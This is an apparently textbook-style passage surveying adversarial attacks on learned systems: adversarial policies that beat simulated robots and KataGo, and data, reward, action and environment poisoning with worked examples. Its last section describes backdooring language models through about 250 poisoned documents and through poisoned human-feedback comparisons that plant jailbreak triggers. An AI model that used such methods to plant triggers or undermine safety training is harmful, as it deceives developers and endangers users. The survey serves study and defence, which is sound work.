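Spammers work under the same restriction, since a filter only receives messages that someone has sent. Changes to pixels often violate this restriction. For example, Huang and colleagues' smallest alterations to Atari screens would disappear if a program saved the screen as an ordinary image. An adversarial policy is therefore closer to the setting of Lowd and Meek, whose attacker submits inputs and watches how the classifier responds but never sees its weights. The adversarial policy is more restricted in one respect, because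 Lowd and Meek's attacker may submit any combination of feature values, including combinations that no email has. Their spammer also wants a message as close as possible to his ideal one, whereas an adversarial policy only has to win.

### Wrestling and blocking in a simulator

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked policies that control simulated robots in four contests:

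- You Shall Not Pass, in which a humanoid runner tries to reach a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it;
- Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out between two humanoids;
- Sumo Humans, in which a humanoid wins by staying upright after its opponent has fallen;
- Sumo Ants, the same contest between four-legged robots.

Each robot observes its opponent's joint positions as well as its own movements and contact forces. The victims came from earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, who trained them by self-play, which here means practicing against older versions of their opponents.

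The attacker trains an opponent while the victim's policy stays frozen, so the attacker faces an ordinary decision process, as in McMahan and colleagues' analysis. The attacker sees what the victim does but knows nothing about its weights. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries using PPO, with a reward only at the end of each contest. Each run lasted 20 million time steps, compared with at least 680 million for the victims, and took about eight hours on four processor cores. They ran the training five times for each victim and kept the best adversary.

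In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of contests and the adversary stopped it in 86%, although the adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. The adversary in Kick and Defend never stood up either.

Lying down loses immediately in Sumo Humans, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of contests while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of contests, fewer than the best normal opponents won. A rule change may partly explain the 88%. Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss if a robot fell before its opponent touched it, while Bansal and colleagues had counted it as a draw.

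### Why the victims fell

An adversary might win simply by getting in the way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary from the victim by fixing the adversary's position in the victim's observations at a typical starting value. The table gives the blocker's win rate in You Shall Not Pass.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | 47% | 78% |
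| **Adversarial** | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse against a normal blocker when it could not see its opponent, but much better against the adversary. The adversary must therefore have been winning through what the runner observed rather than by obstructing it.

Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain why the victims fell. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of contests in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. They won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, so the victims in that game were weak against almost anything unusual.

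Gleave and colleagues also recorded the victims' activations, the outputs of the units inside the network, and fitted a statistical model to the activations against a normal opponent. Under this model, the activations against the adversary were the least likely, and those against a random opponent were only slightly more likely. Since the random opponent hardly ever won in two of the three humanoid contests, unusual activations aren't enough to make a victim fail. The adversary must be finding particular unusual inputs that lead to bad actions.

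Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. A victim's observations include 24 numbers describing its opponent's joints in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, and the adversaries did much worse in Sumo Ants. But the four-legged ants are also harder to topple than the humanoids, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the observations.

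Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to beat a normal blocker. When it trained against both, the normal blocker won 57% of contests, about ten points more than before. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first one had, but by a different method, lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining protects against adversaries that confuse the runner, though not those that obstruct it, and that training against many adversaries might protect against more. One round of retraining in one contest is weak evidence for this, and later experiments with the board game Go are evidence against it.

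### A superhuman victim

The simulated robots were clumsy by human standards, so a lack of skill might explain their failures. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman with more than 128 visits.

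"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" assumes gray-box access, where the attacker can run the Go program KataGo's network on any position but can't read its weights. The adversary also uses a tree search, with KataGo's network choosing the opponent's replies. An adversary with random starting weights would lose every game to the full program, so it trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against the latest version with more and more search.

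The first adversary exploited the rules on passing. A Go game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules in use, a region that contains stones of both colours counts for neither player, even if one side's stones are hopeless. KataGo without search passed while hopeless enemy stones remained in its territory, and lost 99.9% of games. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, but KataGo had trained under these rules. The attack mostly failed when KataGo searched with as few as eight visits, and a hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely.

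Repeating the attack against KataGo with that rule in place produced a far more serious adversary. It builds a small group of stones, lures KataGo into surrounding the group with a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary's win rates against KataGo without the passing rule were as follows.

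| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| **1 (no search)** | 100% | 1,000 |
| **4,096** | 97% | 1,000 |
| **1 million** | 82% | 50 |
| **10 million** | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million. It could still have won from each position, but it chose a losing move in all five.

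Training the adversary took 2,223 days of computing on a V100, a type of graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

The adversary uses only legal moves. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) describes a different attack, in which adding "meaningless" stones to a position leads Go programs to make mistakes that a beginner would notice. Wang and colleagues object that such a position can imply that the program itself chose a bad move earlier, and that an attacker who could dictate the program's moves might as well make it resign.

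### People and other programs

One author, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the highest-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more top programs.

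The adversary did less well against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Even these rates are high, because the best human players almost never beat these programs. But the expert, who understood the adversary's strategy, beat Leela Zero when it was using 100,000 visits. The difference suggests that the programs share the weakness, but that the details of the adversary's play are specific to KataGo.

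### Three defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100 days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

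Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second defence, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer as its network. KataGo's convolutional network builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble recognising a large ring, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. The next table gives the results of attacks trained against each victim after its own training had finished.

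| Victim | Adversary's compute as a share of victim's | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KataGo, 2022, no defence** | 10% | 97% | – |
| **KataGo, December 2023** | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| **KataGo, May 2024** | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| **Nine rounds of training** | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| **Vision transformer** | 467% | – | 78% |

(The first share differs from the 14% above because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training. The shares include the training of any earlier adversary from which an attack started. The transformer's adversary had a large head start of this kind, and its extra training took 73% as much compute as the transformer.)

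Every adversary in the table captures a ring. The rings differ in size and in the shape of the group inside. A person who knows how to stop one can stop them all, but KataGo's network did not generalise from the rings it had trained on to slightly different ones. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that needs no ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

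The defences worked well against attacks they were trained against. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added training positions from the two-stone attack and from the ring attack that had beaten the December version. The May version then lost none of 200 games to the two-stone attack at 512 visits, and only 3% of games to the ring attack at 4,096 visits. The successful attack on the May version started from the 2023 adversary and took 293 more V100 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo.

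In the nine-round experiment, by contrast, training KataGo to beat each new adversary took only 282 V100 GPU-days in total, while training the adversaries took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues still conclude that attackers have the advantage, since an attacker needs only one ring that the victim misjudges. But given how much compute the attacks took, a more efficient way to generate varied ones would probably help the defender a great deal, and Tseng and colleagues propose looking for one.

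The nine-round victim also shows that testing against a single adversary can mislead. One adversary, trained from an early starting point, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A designer who ran only that test might have thought the victim nearly safe with enough search, but the adversary in the table won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Tests of attacks on observations can mislead in a similar way. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that the attack settings that work best against one defence often fail against others.

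The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents with its own weaknesses may never learn to exploit a badly placed ring.

### Does high average skill make a policy robust?

Wang and colleagues conclude that high average skill does not guarantee good worst-case performance, because KataGo beats the best human players but loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat. A Go novice among the authors beat this adversary, which had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

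Because the adversary loses to beginners, its wins over KataGo must come from exploiting a specific flaw. Losing to a better player would show only that KataGo could improve. Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so every program must have some opponent that beats it.

The standard measure of the flaw's size is the policy's exploitability, the amount by which its best-informed opponent can exceed the minimax value of the game. If two Go players swap colours after every game, the minimax value is a 50% win rate for each, by symmetry. An adversary wins 97% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

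One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that skill guarantees robustness, but the evidence is mixed on whether more skill tends to bring more robustness. Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison at different stages of training, and both became more vulnerable to the original ring attack as they became stronger. But additional search made KataGo stronger and harder to exploit, so the answer may depend on where the skill comes from.

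It is also uncertain how far the result extends beyond Go. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy case for a defender because the attacker has few options at each turn, the program is far better than any human, and a zero-sum game requires no compromise between playing well and being hard to exploit. If robustness fails here, they expect it to be harder to achieve in less orderly settings. However, if self-play is the cause, the failure may be little evidence about systems trained in other ways, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Both groups mention methods from poker and Stratego that aim directly at an equilibrium and may be more robust, but neither tested them.

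### Games as queries

A practical objection is that these attacks need an enormous number of games against a victim that never changes. The ring adversary trained on about 1.01 million games. If each game counts as one query answered "won" or "lost", that is more than the median of 261,000 queries, but less than the maximum of 6.5 million, that Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed against naive Bayes with a full dictionary.

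KataGo's attacker learns much more from a game than who won. For each move, the adversary's search makes 600 visits, and about half of them require an evaluation by KataGo's network. A game of 240 moves, half of them the adversary's, would involve about 36,000 evaluations, and the whole training run probably involved more than ten billion. An attacker who could only play ordinary games against a remote server would have far less to learn from. Training an adversary is also not guaranteed to succeed, unlike the algorithms for which Lowd and Meek proved such a guarantee.

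Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least compute needed to train an adversary with a given win rate. This resembles query complexity more than minimal adversarial cost, because it measures the effort of finding an attack, not of using it. Experiments can only give upper bounds on this minimum. For example, training an adversary that beats the May 2024 version of KataGo 75% of the time takes at most 9% of the compute used to train KataGo itself, but a better method might need much less. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that might save compute by searching for game situations in which a policy fails, instead of training an opponent, though an attacker would still have to bring such a situation about.

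The number of queries matters less when the attacker has his own copy of the victim. Anyone can download KataGo and play against it in private, so its developers can't detect or limit the practice games. Gleave and colleagues add that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, which also gives an attacker a fixed target.

Transfer also spreads the effort of finding an attack over more victims. Once the million games had produced the strategy, a person could learn it from some game records and use it against other programs, just as a spammer can reuse one list of good words for many messages. The objection is therefore strongest when the victim is available only as a remote service and no similar system is public.

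The retraining experiments partly address the objection that the victim never changes. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries trained against a series of KataGo versions released between August and December 2023, and still won 65% of games against the December version at 4,096 visits. But the attacker could run each version without limit before the next one replaced it. Tseng and colleagues suggest, for future work, a harder test in which the victim learns from the attacker's games while the attacker is still training.

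## Poisoned training data, rewards and environments

An attacker who can influence what a system learns can create new flaws instead of looking for existing ones. Spam filters retrain on mail that spammers have sent, and a robot may learn from rewards or records that other people can alter. The damage from such poisoning depends on the share of the data the attacker controls and which errors he wants to cause.

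### How much corruption a learner can tolerate

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a poisoner who knows the true classification rule, the distribution of honest examples and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The learner requests malicious and legitimate examples separately. Each request returns an honest example with probability 1 − β, and otherwise returns any example the poisoner chooses. The learner must find a classifier whose error is below ε on honest inputs of each class.

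Their limit on β is ε/(1 + ε) for all but trivial sets of rules, so a target error of 5% requires a corrupted share below 4.76%.

The proof uses two rules that label two inputs, *u* and *w*, in opposite ways. Under rule 1, *u* is malicious and *w* is legitimate, and under rule 2 the labels are swapped. Whichever rule is true, the malicious input of the two makes up a fraction ε of uncorrupted malicious examples, and the legitimate one makes up a fraction ε of uncorrupted legitimate examples. When the learner requests malicious examples, the adversary inserts the legitimate one. The learner then sees the following shares.

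| True rule | Share of *u* | Share of *w* |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule 1** | (1 − β)ε | β |
| **Rule 2** | β | (1 − β)ε |

The rows are identical if β = (1 − β)ε, which gives β = ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 5%, *u* and *w* each make up 4.76% of the sample under both rules. The adversary does the same to the legitimate examples, so the learner cannot tell which rule is true, however much data it has. Whatever label it gives *u* is wrong under one of the rules, and its error under that rule is at least 5%.

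Just below the limit, learning is possible but needs a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that if the corrupted share is Δ below the limit, the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² examples, plus a term that grows with the complexity of the rules. With ε = 5%, the first term is 2,000 when Δ is 0.5 percentage points and 200,000 when Δ is 0.05 percentage points.

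Random errors are much less harmful than malicious ones. Kearns and Li cite a result by Angluin and Laird that some sets of rules remain learnable when almost half of all labels are wrong, if the errors are random. A learner that sees examples of only one class is even easier to poison than one that sees both. Suppose the rule is a list of features that must be present or absent, chosen from *n* features. Such a learner can tolerate a maliciously corrupted share of less than ε/(*n* − 1), where ε is the target error rate. For 100 features and a target of 5%, that is about one example in 2,000.

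A learner can do better by randomising. In the proof above, a classifier that tosses a coin whenever it sees *u* or *w* has an error of only 2.5% under either rule. Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for classifiers that toss coins, but this example shows that the limit does not. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that half the deterministic error is achievable in general. If the adversary controls a share η of the data, the best possible error is

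½ × η / (1 − η)

and a learner can get close to it with a reasonable number of examples, which had been an open question since 1999. The coin matters only if single inputs like *u* make up a noticeable share of the data. Otherwise, a deterministic classifier can do about as well.

Blanc also considers an adversary who sees the whole honest data set before choosing which examples to replace. Someone who deletes a robot's falls from its records has this advantage. If the adversary controls 10% of the data, the best guaranteed error is 20% for a deterministic classifier and 15% for a randomised one. The best guaranteed error drops to 10% if the learner knows the true distribution of inputs, which it can estimate from enough trustworthy unlabelled examples.

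### Poisoning a spam filter

Real attackers have less power than Kearns and Li's adversary. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) assumes that an attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the victim labels all the attack messages as spam. The attacker wants the filter to block legitimate mail.

SpamBayes gives each word a score of roughly *s*/(*s* + *h*), where *s* is the share of spam that contains the word and *h* is the share of legitimate mail that does. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam that contains as many different words as possible. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" occurs in 2 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones, so its score is 0.09. After the filter trains on 101 attack messages, the word occurs in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score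 is 0.83. The score of a word that occurred in 500 spam messages and 2,000 legitimate ones before the attack rises only from 0.20 to 0.23. The attack therefore depends on the many less common words in ordinary mail.

With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail as spam or "unsure". The attacker built the messages from the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups. The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because each message was very long. At 2% of messages, the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

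Barreno and colleagues repeated the attacks on smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, where 1% is about ten emails. The table shows the effect on legitimate mail.

| Words in the attack | Delivered | Unsure | Blocked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| **English dictionary** | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| **Common Usenet words** | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| **Every possible word** | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

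Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each message before the main filter trains on it. It trains small filters with and without the message and compares their accuracy on 100 messages whose labels are known. If adding the message lowers accuracy much more than an ordinary message would, the defence discards it. The defence discarded every dictionary message, and the filter went back to delivering 95% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, it wrongly discarded about 3% of messages and reduced the share of legitimate mail delivered from 97% to 95%, but raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%. Training took about a hundred times as long with the defence.

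The defence was much less effective against focused attacks, in which the attacker guesses words from the one message he wants blocked. The next table shows how often the target message still reached the inbox when attack messages again made up 1% of the training data.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Delivered, no defence | Delivered, with defence |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 78% | 79% |
| **30%** | 30% | 36% |
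| **50%** | 5.8% | 19% |
| **100%** | 0% | 21% |

A focused attack hardly affects the 100 test messages, because they have little in common with the target. Even when the attacker guessed every word in the target, the defence discarded only a quarter of the attack messages. An attacker might also get past the defence by splitting a dictionary among many emails, since each would do little harm alone and the defence tests each message separately.

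Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds to the scores in the poisoned data. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder during a dictionary attack, but the filter then labelled almost all spam "unsure".

### Choosing the worst training example

A dictionary attack is easy to design because each word's score depends only on how often that word occurs. In a support vector machine, one new example can move the whole boundary, so the attacker has to predict how the classifier will respond. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, express this as an optimisation on two levels:

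outer problem: choose *x* to maximise the loss of *f*ₓ on validation data

inner problem: *f*ₓ is the classifier that results from training on the original data plus (*x*, *y*)

The attacker fixes the label *y* and looks for the most harmful *x*. This is a Stackelberg game in which the attacker leads and the learner's training algorithm computes the best response.

A made-up filter with a single feature shows how the levels interact. Its threshold is halfway between the average legitimate score, 0, and the average malicious score, 4. If the attacker adds one example with score *x* to the 24 legitimate ones, solving the inner problem gives a legitimate average of *x*/25 and a threshold of 2 + *x*/50. In the outer problem, the attacker wants the threshold as high as possible, and he can raise it indefinitely unless *x* is limited. With *x* = 50, the threshold rises from 2 to 3, and malicious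 inputs that score between 2 and 3 now get through.

A support vector machine has no such simple formula, but moving one training example slightly usually changes the trained classifier smoothly. To find the direction in which moving *x* raises the validation loss fastest, Biggio and colleagues differentiate the conditions that an optimal classifier must satisfy. The attack starts from a copy of a training example with its label flipped. It moves the copy a small step in that direction, retrains the classifier, and repeats until the loss stops rising. For linear classifiers, the researchers also had to limit how far the example could move.

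In tests of the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs shown. According to Kearns and Li's formula, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can force an error of only about 1% on the best possible deterministic learner. The comparison is inexact because the formula allows the learner unlimited data, but it suggests that most of the damage came from how support vector machines learn.

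The attacker in this experiment knew the training data and chose the label of his example. Biggio and colleagues suggest that he could use similar data of his own instead, but they regard the need to control labels as an important practical limitation. If people label the data, the poisoned example must also look to them like it belongs to the wrong class. The attack on SpamBayes avoids this problem because its messages really are spam.

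### The smallest change to a reward function

A reinforcement learner has no labels to falsify, but it does have rewards. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who wants the learner to adopt a particular target policy, π†. He knows the true rewards *R̄* and replaces them with the closest rewards that make π† optimal by a margin *m*:

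minimise ‖*R* − *R̄*‖₂

subject to score(π†) ≥ score(π) + *m* for every other deterministic policy π

The score is the expected return times 1 − γ, so a policy that earns 1 at every step scores 1.

Suppose a robot has one state and two actions. Walking earns 1 per step and creeping earns 0.6, but an attacker wants creeping to appear better by 0.1. This requires shifting the difference between the rewards by 0.5. Changing only one reward by 0.5 gives a change with an ℓ₂ norm of 0.5. Splitting the shift equally between the two rewards reduces the norm to √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35, because the ℓ₂ norm penalises large changes disproportionately. The robot then receives 0.75 for walking and 0.85 for creeping, so it learns to creep, even though the true reward for creeping is still 0.6.

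With more states, changing an action also affects where the agent goes next, but the attacker still only has to compare π† with policies that differ from it in one state. Banihashem and colleagues note that the problem always has exactly one solution if every policy visits every state.

### Reasoning backwards from the attack

The defender can exploit the attacker's economy. Suppose the robot knows that an attacker has made the smallest possible change, with a margin of 0.1. It sees 0.75 and 0.85, so the true rewards must be

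walking: 0.75 + *z*, creeping: 0.85 − *z*

for some *z* of zero or more. If the robot walks with probability *p*, its true score is

0.85 − 0.1*p* + (2*p* − 1)*z*

If *p* is below one half, the score falls without limit as *z* rises. Otherwise the worst case is *z* = 0, where the score is highest at *p* = ½. So the robot should toss a coin at each step, which gives it a score of 0.8 whatever *z* is. The attack had lowered the robot's score by 0.4 compared with walking, and the defence recovers half of that.

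Banihashem and colleagues show how to compute this defence efficiently for any finite decision process of the kind they study. They prove that the resulting policy scores at least as well under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones, so the agent can calculate a guarantee without knowing the true rewards. If a further condition holds, they also bound the remaining loss in terms of the loss without a defence. When actions don't affect which states the agent visits, the bound is about half the undefended loss, and in the example it equals the 0.2 that the robot still loses. If this further condition fails, the defence can do worse than the attacker's policy by any amount.

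The defender also has to guess the margin. If the robot assumes a margin of at most 0.05, it concludes from the gap of 0.1 that there was no attack, and it creeps. Banihashem and colleagues prove that underestimating the margin always leaves the agent with the attacker's policy. Overestimating it can do harm when there is no attack. If the true rewards are 0.75 and 0.85, a robot that assumes an attack tosses its coin and loses 0.05 per step. A strategic attacker could choose a margin just above what the defender expects, although a larger margin requires larger changes to the rewards. Banihashem and colleagues leave that game to future work.

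The guarantee also depends on the attacker making the smallest change. Suppose he leaves the reward for walking at 1 and raises the reward for creeping to 1.1. The margin is still 0.1 and the robot still tosses a coin, but it now calculates a guaranteed score of 1.05 and gets 0.8. An attacker can therefore make the guarantee false with a change of size 0.5 instead of 0.35.

### Poisoning actions, environments and records

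Action poisoning changes an agent's actions during training. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) places an attacker between the agent and its environment. When the agent chooses an action, the attacker can substitute another, and the agent attributes the result to the action it chose. The attacker tries to keep the number of substitutions low.

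An attacker can swap the best action with the target action whenever the agent chooses either. The agent then learns to choose the target action, but it still receives the reward for the best one, and the attacker has to intervene forever. Liu and Lai propose leaving the target action unchanged and replacing every other choice with the action that is worst if the agent follows the target policy afterwards. Suppose the robot can also stand still, for a reward of 0. Whenever it tries to walk, the attacker makes it stand still. Walking now seems to be worth 0, so the robot prefers to creep.

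An agent that learns well makes this attack cheap, because it soon stops trying actions that seem bad. Let *G*(*T*) be a limit on the agent's regret over *T* steps, meaning its total shortfall from the optimal policy. Let Δ be the smallest gap, over all states, between the value of the target policy and the value of starting with the worst action instead. Liu and Lai prove that the expected number of substitutions is at most

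*G*(*T*) / Δ

For the robot, Δ is 0.6. If its regret is at most √*T*, the attacker needs to make substitutions on at most about 0.17% of steps in a run of a million (about 1,700 substitutions), and at most 0.017% in a run of a hundred million. The agent also departs from the target policy on at most *G*(*T*)/Δ steps.

This attacker knows the environment. Liu and Lai also describe an attacker who starts out knowing neither the environment nor the learning algorithm and estimates the values from observations. This attack still succeeds against any agent whose average regret shrinks towards zero, and the share of altered actions also shrinks towards zero.

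However, an attacker who leaves the target action alone can't impose the worst possible policy. If the robot could only walk and creep, he could make walking seem as bad as creeping but no worse, because he would have no worse action to substitute. He could still teach the robot to choose creeping by swapping the two actions, but he would have to intervene at every step, and the robot would actually walk and earn the full reward. A reward poisoner doesn't have this problem because he can set the reward to any value.

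Environment poisoning changes the transition probabilities. In the earlier example of a robot that may fall, walking on a hard floor was worth 7.57 and creeping was worth 6. If someone makes the training floor slippery enough to raise the chance of falling from 10% to 21%, the value of walking drops to slightly less than 6. The robot learns to creep and keeps creeping on the normal floor. Liu and Lai credit Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) with an attack of this kind, in which the attacker knows the original decision process and replaces it with a poisoned one.

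If the robot learns from logged data instead of trial and error, an attacker can get the same result by falsifying records. Suppose the log contains 100 steps of walking, with 10 falls. Changing 11 successful steps into falls raises the estimated chance of a fall from 10% to 21%. A log of 1,000 steps with the same fall rate would require 110 changes, so more data doesn't help the learner if the attacker controls the same share of it. In 2019, according to Liu and Lai, Ma and colleagues studied an attacker who alters only the rewards in such a log.

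Liu and Lai list the robust training of Pinto and colleagues among empirical studies of action poisoning. In both robust training and action poisoning, an adversary interferes while the agent is learning. A poisoning attacker interferes selectively, to make a policy he has chosen look best, while the adversary in Pinto and colleagues' work makes whatever the robot does harder, which gives the robot useful practice.

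### Learners that choose their own data

A spam filter that learns from mail labelled by people will keep receiving unpoisoned examples after an attack, whatever it has learned, but a reinforcement learner may not, because its policy determines which data it collects next. Suppose the robot tries walking and creeping once each and then always takes the action with the higher average reward. The attacker changes the first reward for walking from 1 to 0. The robot now estimates a reward of 0 for walking and 0.6 for creeping, so it never walks again and never discovers the error.

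Exploration helps if the attack is brief. After two uncorrupted tries, the average reward for walking is 2/3, and the robot goes back to walking. Exploration isn't enough against Liu and Lai's attacker, because the attacker corrupts every exploratory step and only those.

Corruption-robust learning aims for guarantees that hold even when an adversary corrupts a limited number of episodes arbitrarily. Banihashem and colleagues cite several such methods for reinforcement learning and for bandit problems, which have only one state. Liu and Lai's bound implies that to withstand *C* altered actions, a learner's regret limit must be more than about *C*Δ. Otherwise the attacker has enough substitutions to replace every choice he dislikes. For the robot, withstanding 1,000 substitutions means accepting a possible regret of at least 600, most of it from continuing to try actions that seem bad.

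Another agent can also poison a learner without falsifying anything. Suppose a warehouse robot is learning which of two aisles is faster, and a competitor's robot blocks the shorter one whenever the learner enters it. The learner records the long delays correctly, so checking its records for false entries wouldn't reveal the attack. It learns to avoid that aisle, and if the competitor then leaves, it may never discover that the aisle has become faster. Liu and Lai point out that, from the agent's point of view, an attacker and the environment together form a new environment. The same is true of a competitor that only drives around. The adversaries that beat KataGo exploited a finished policy, whereas this competitor affects the policy while it is being learned.

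### Backdoors and large models

Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until its input contains the attacker's trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Gibberish is an easy response to teach, and the result may not extend to more complicated behaviour or much larger models.

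This is consistent with Kearns and Li, even though the poisoned share was far below one percent, because their limit concerns average error on honest inputs. They note that a learner can safely ignore very rare inputs, which contribute almost nothing to that average. A trigger phrase is such an input. A developer who knows that only a tiny share of the data is poisoned can therefore conclude that average error need not rise much, but can't rule out a backdoor.

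Attackers can also poison reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr studied an annotator who prefers harmful answers whenever the prompt contains a trigger. Mislabelling 0.5% of the comparisons made the reward model much less accurate on prompts with the trigger. For the language model to learn the backdoor, the attacker had to mislabel about 5%, a large share for one annotator in a big project. In *PoisonBench* (2025), Fu and colleagues tested poisoned preference data on a range of language models and found that larger models weren't reliably more resistant.
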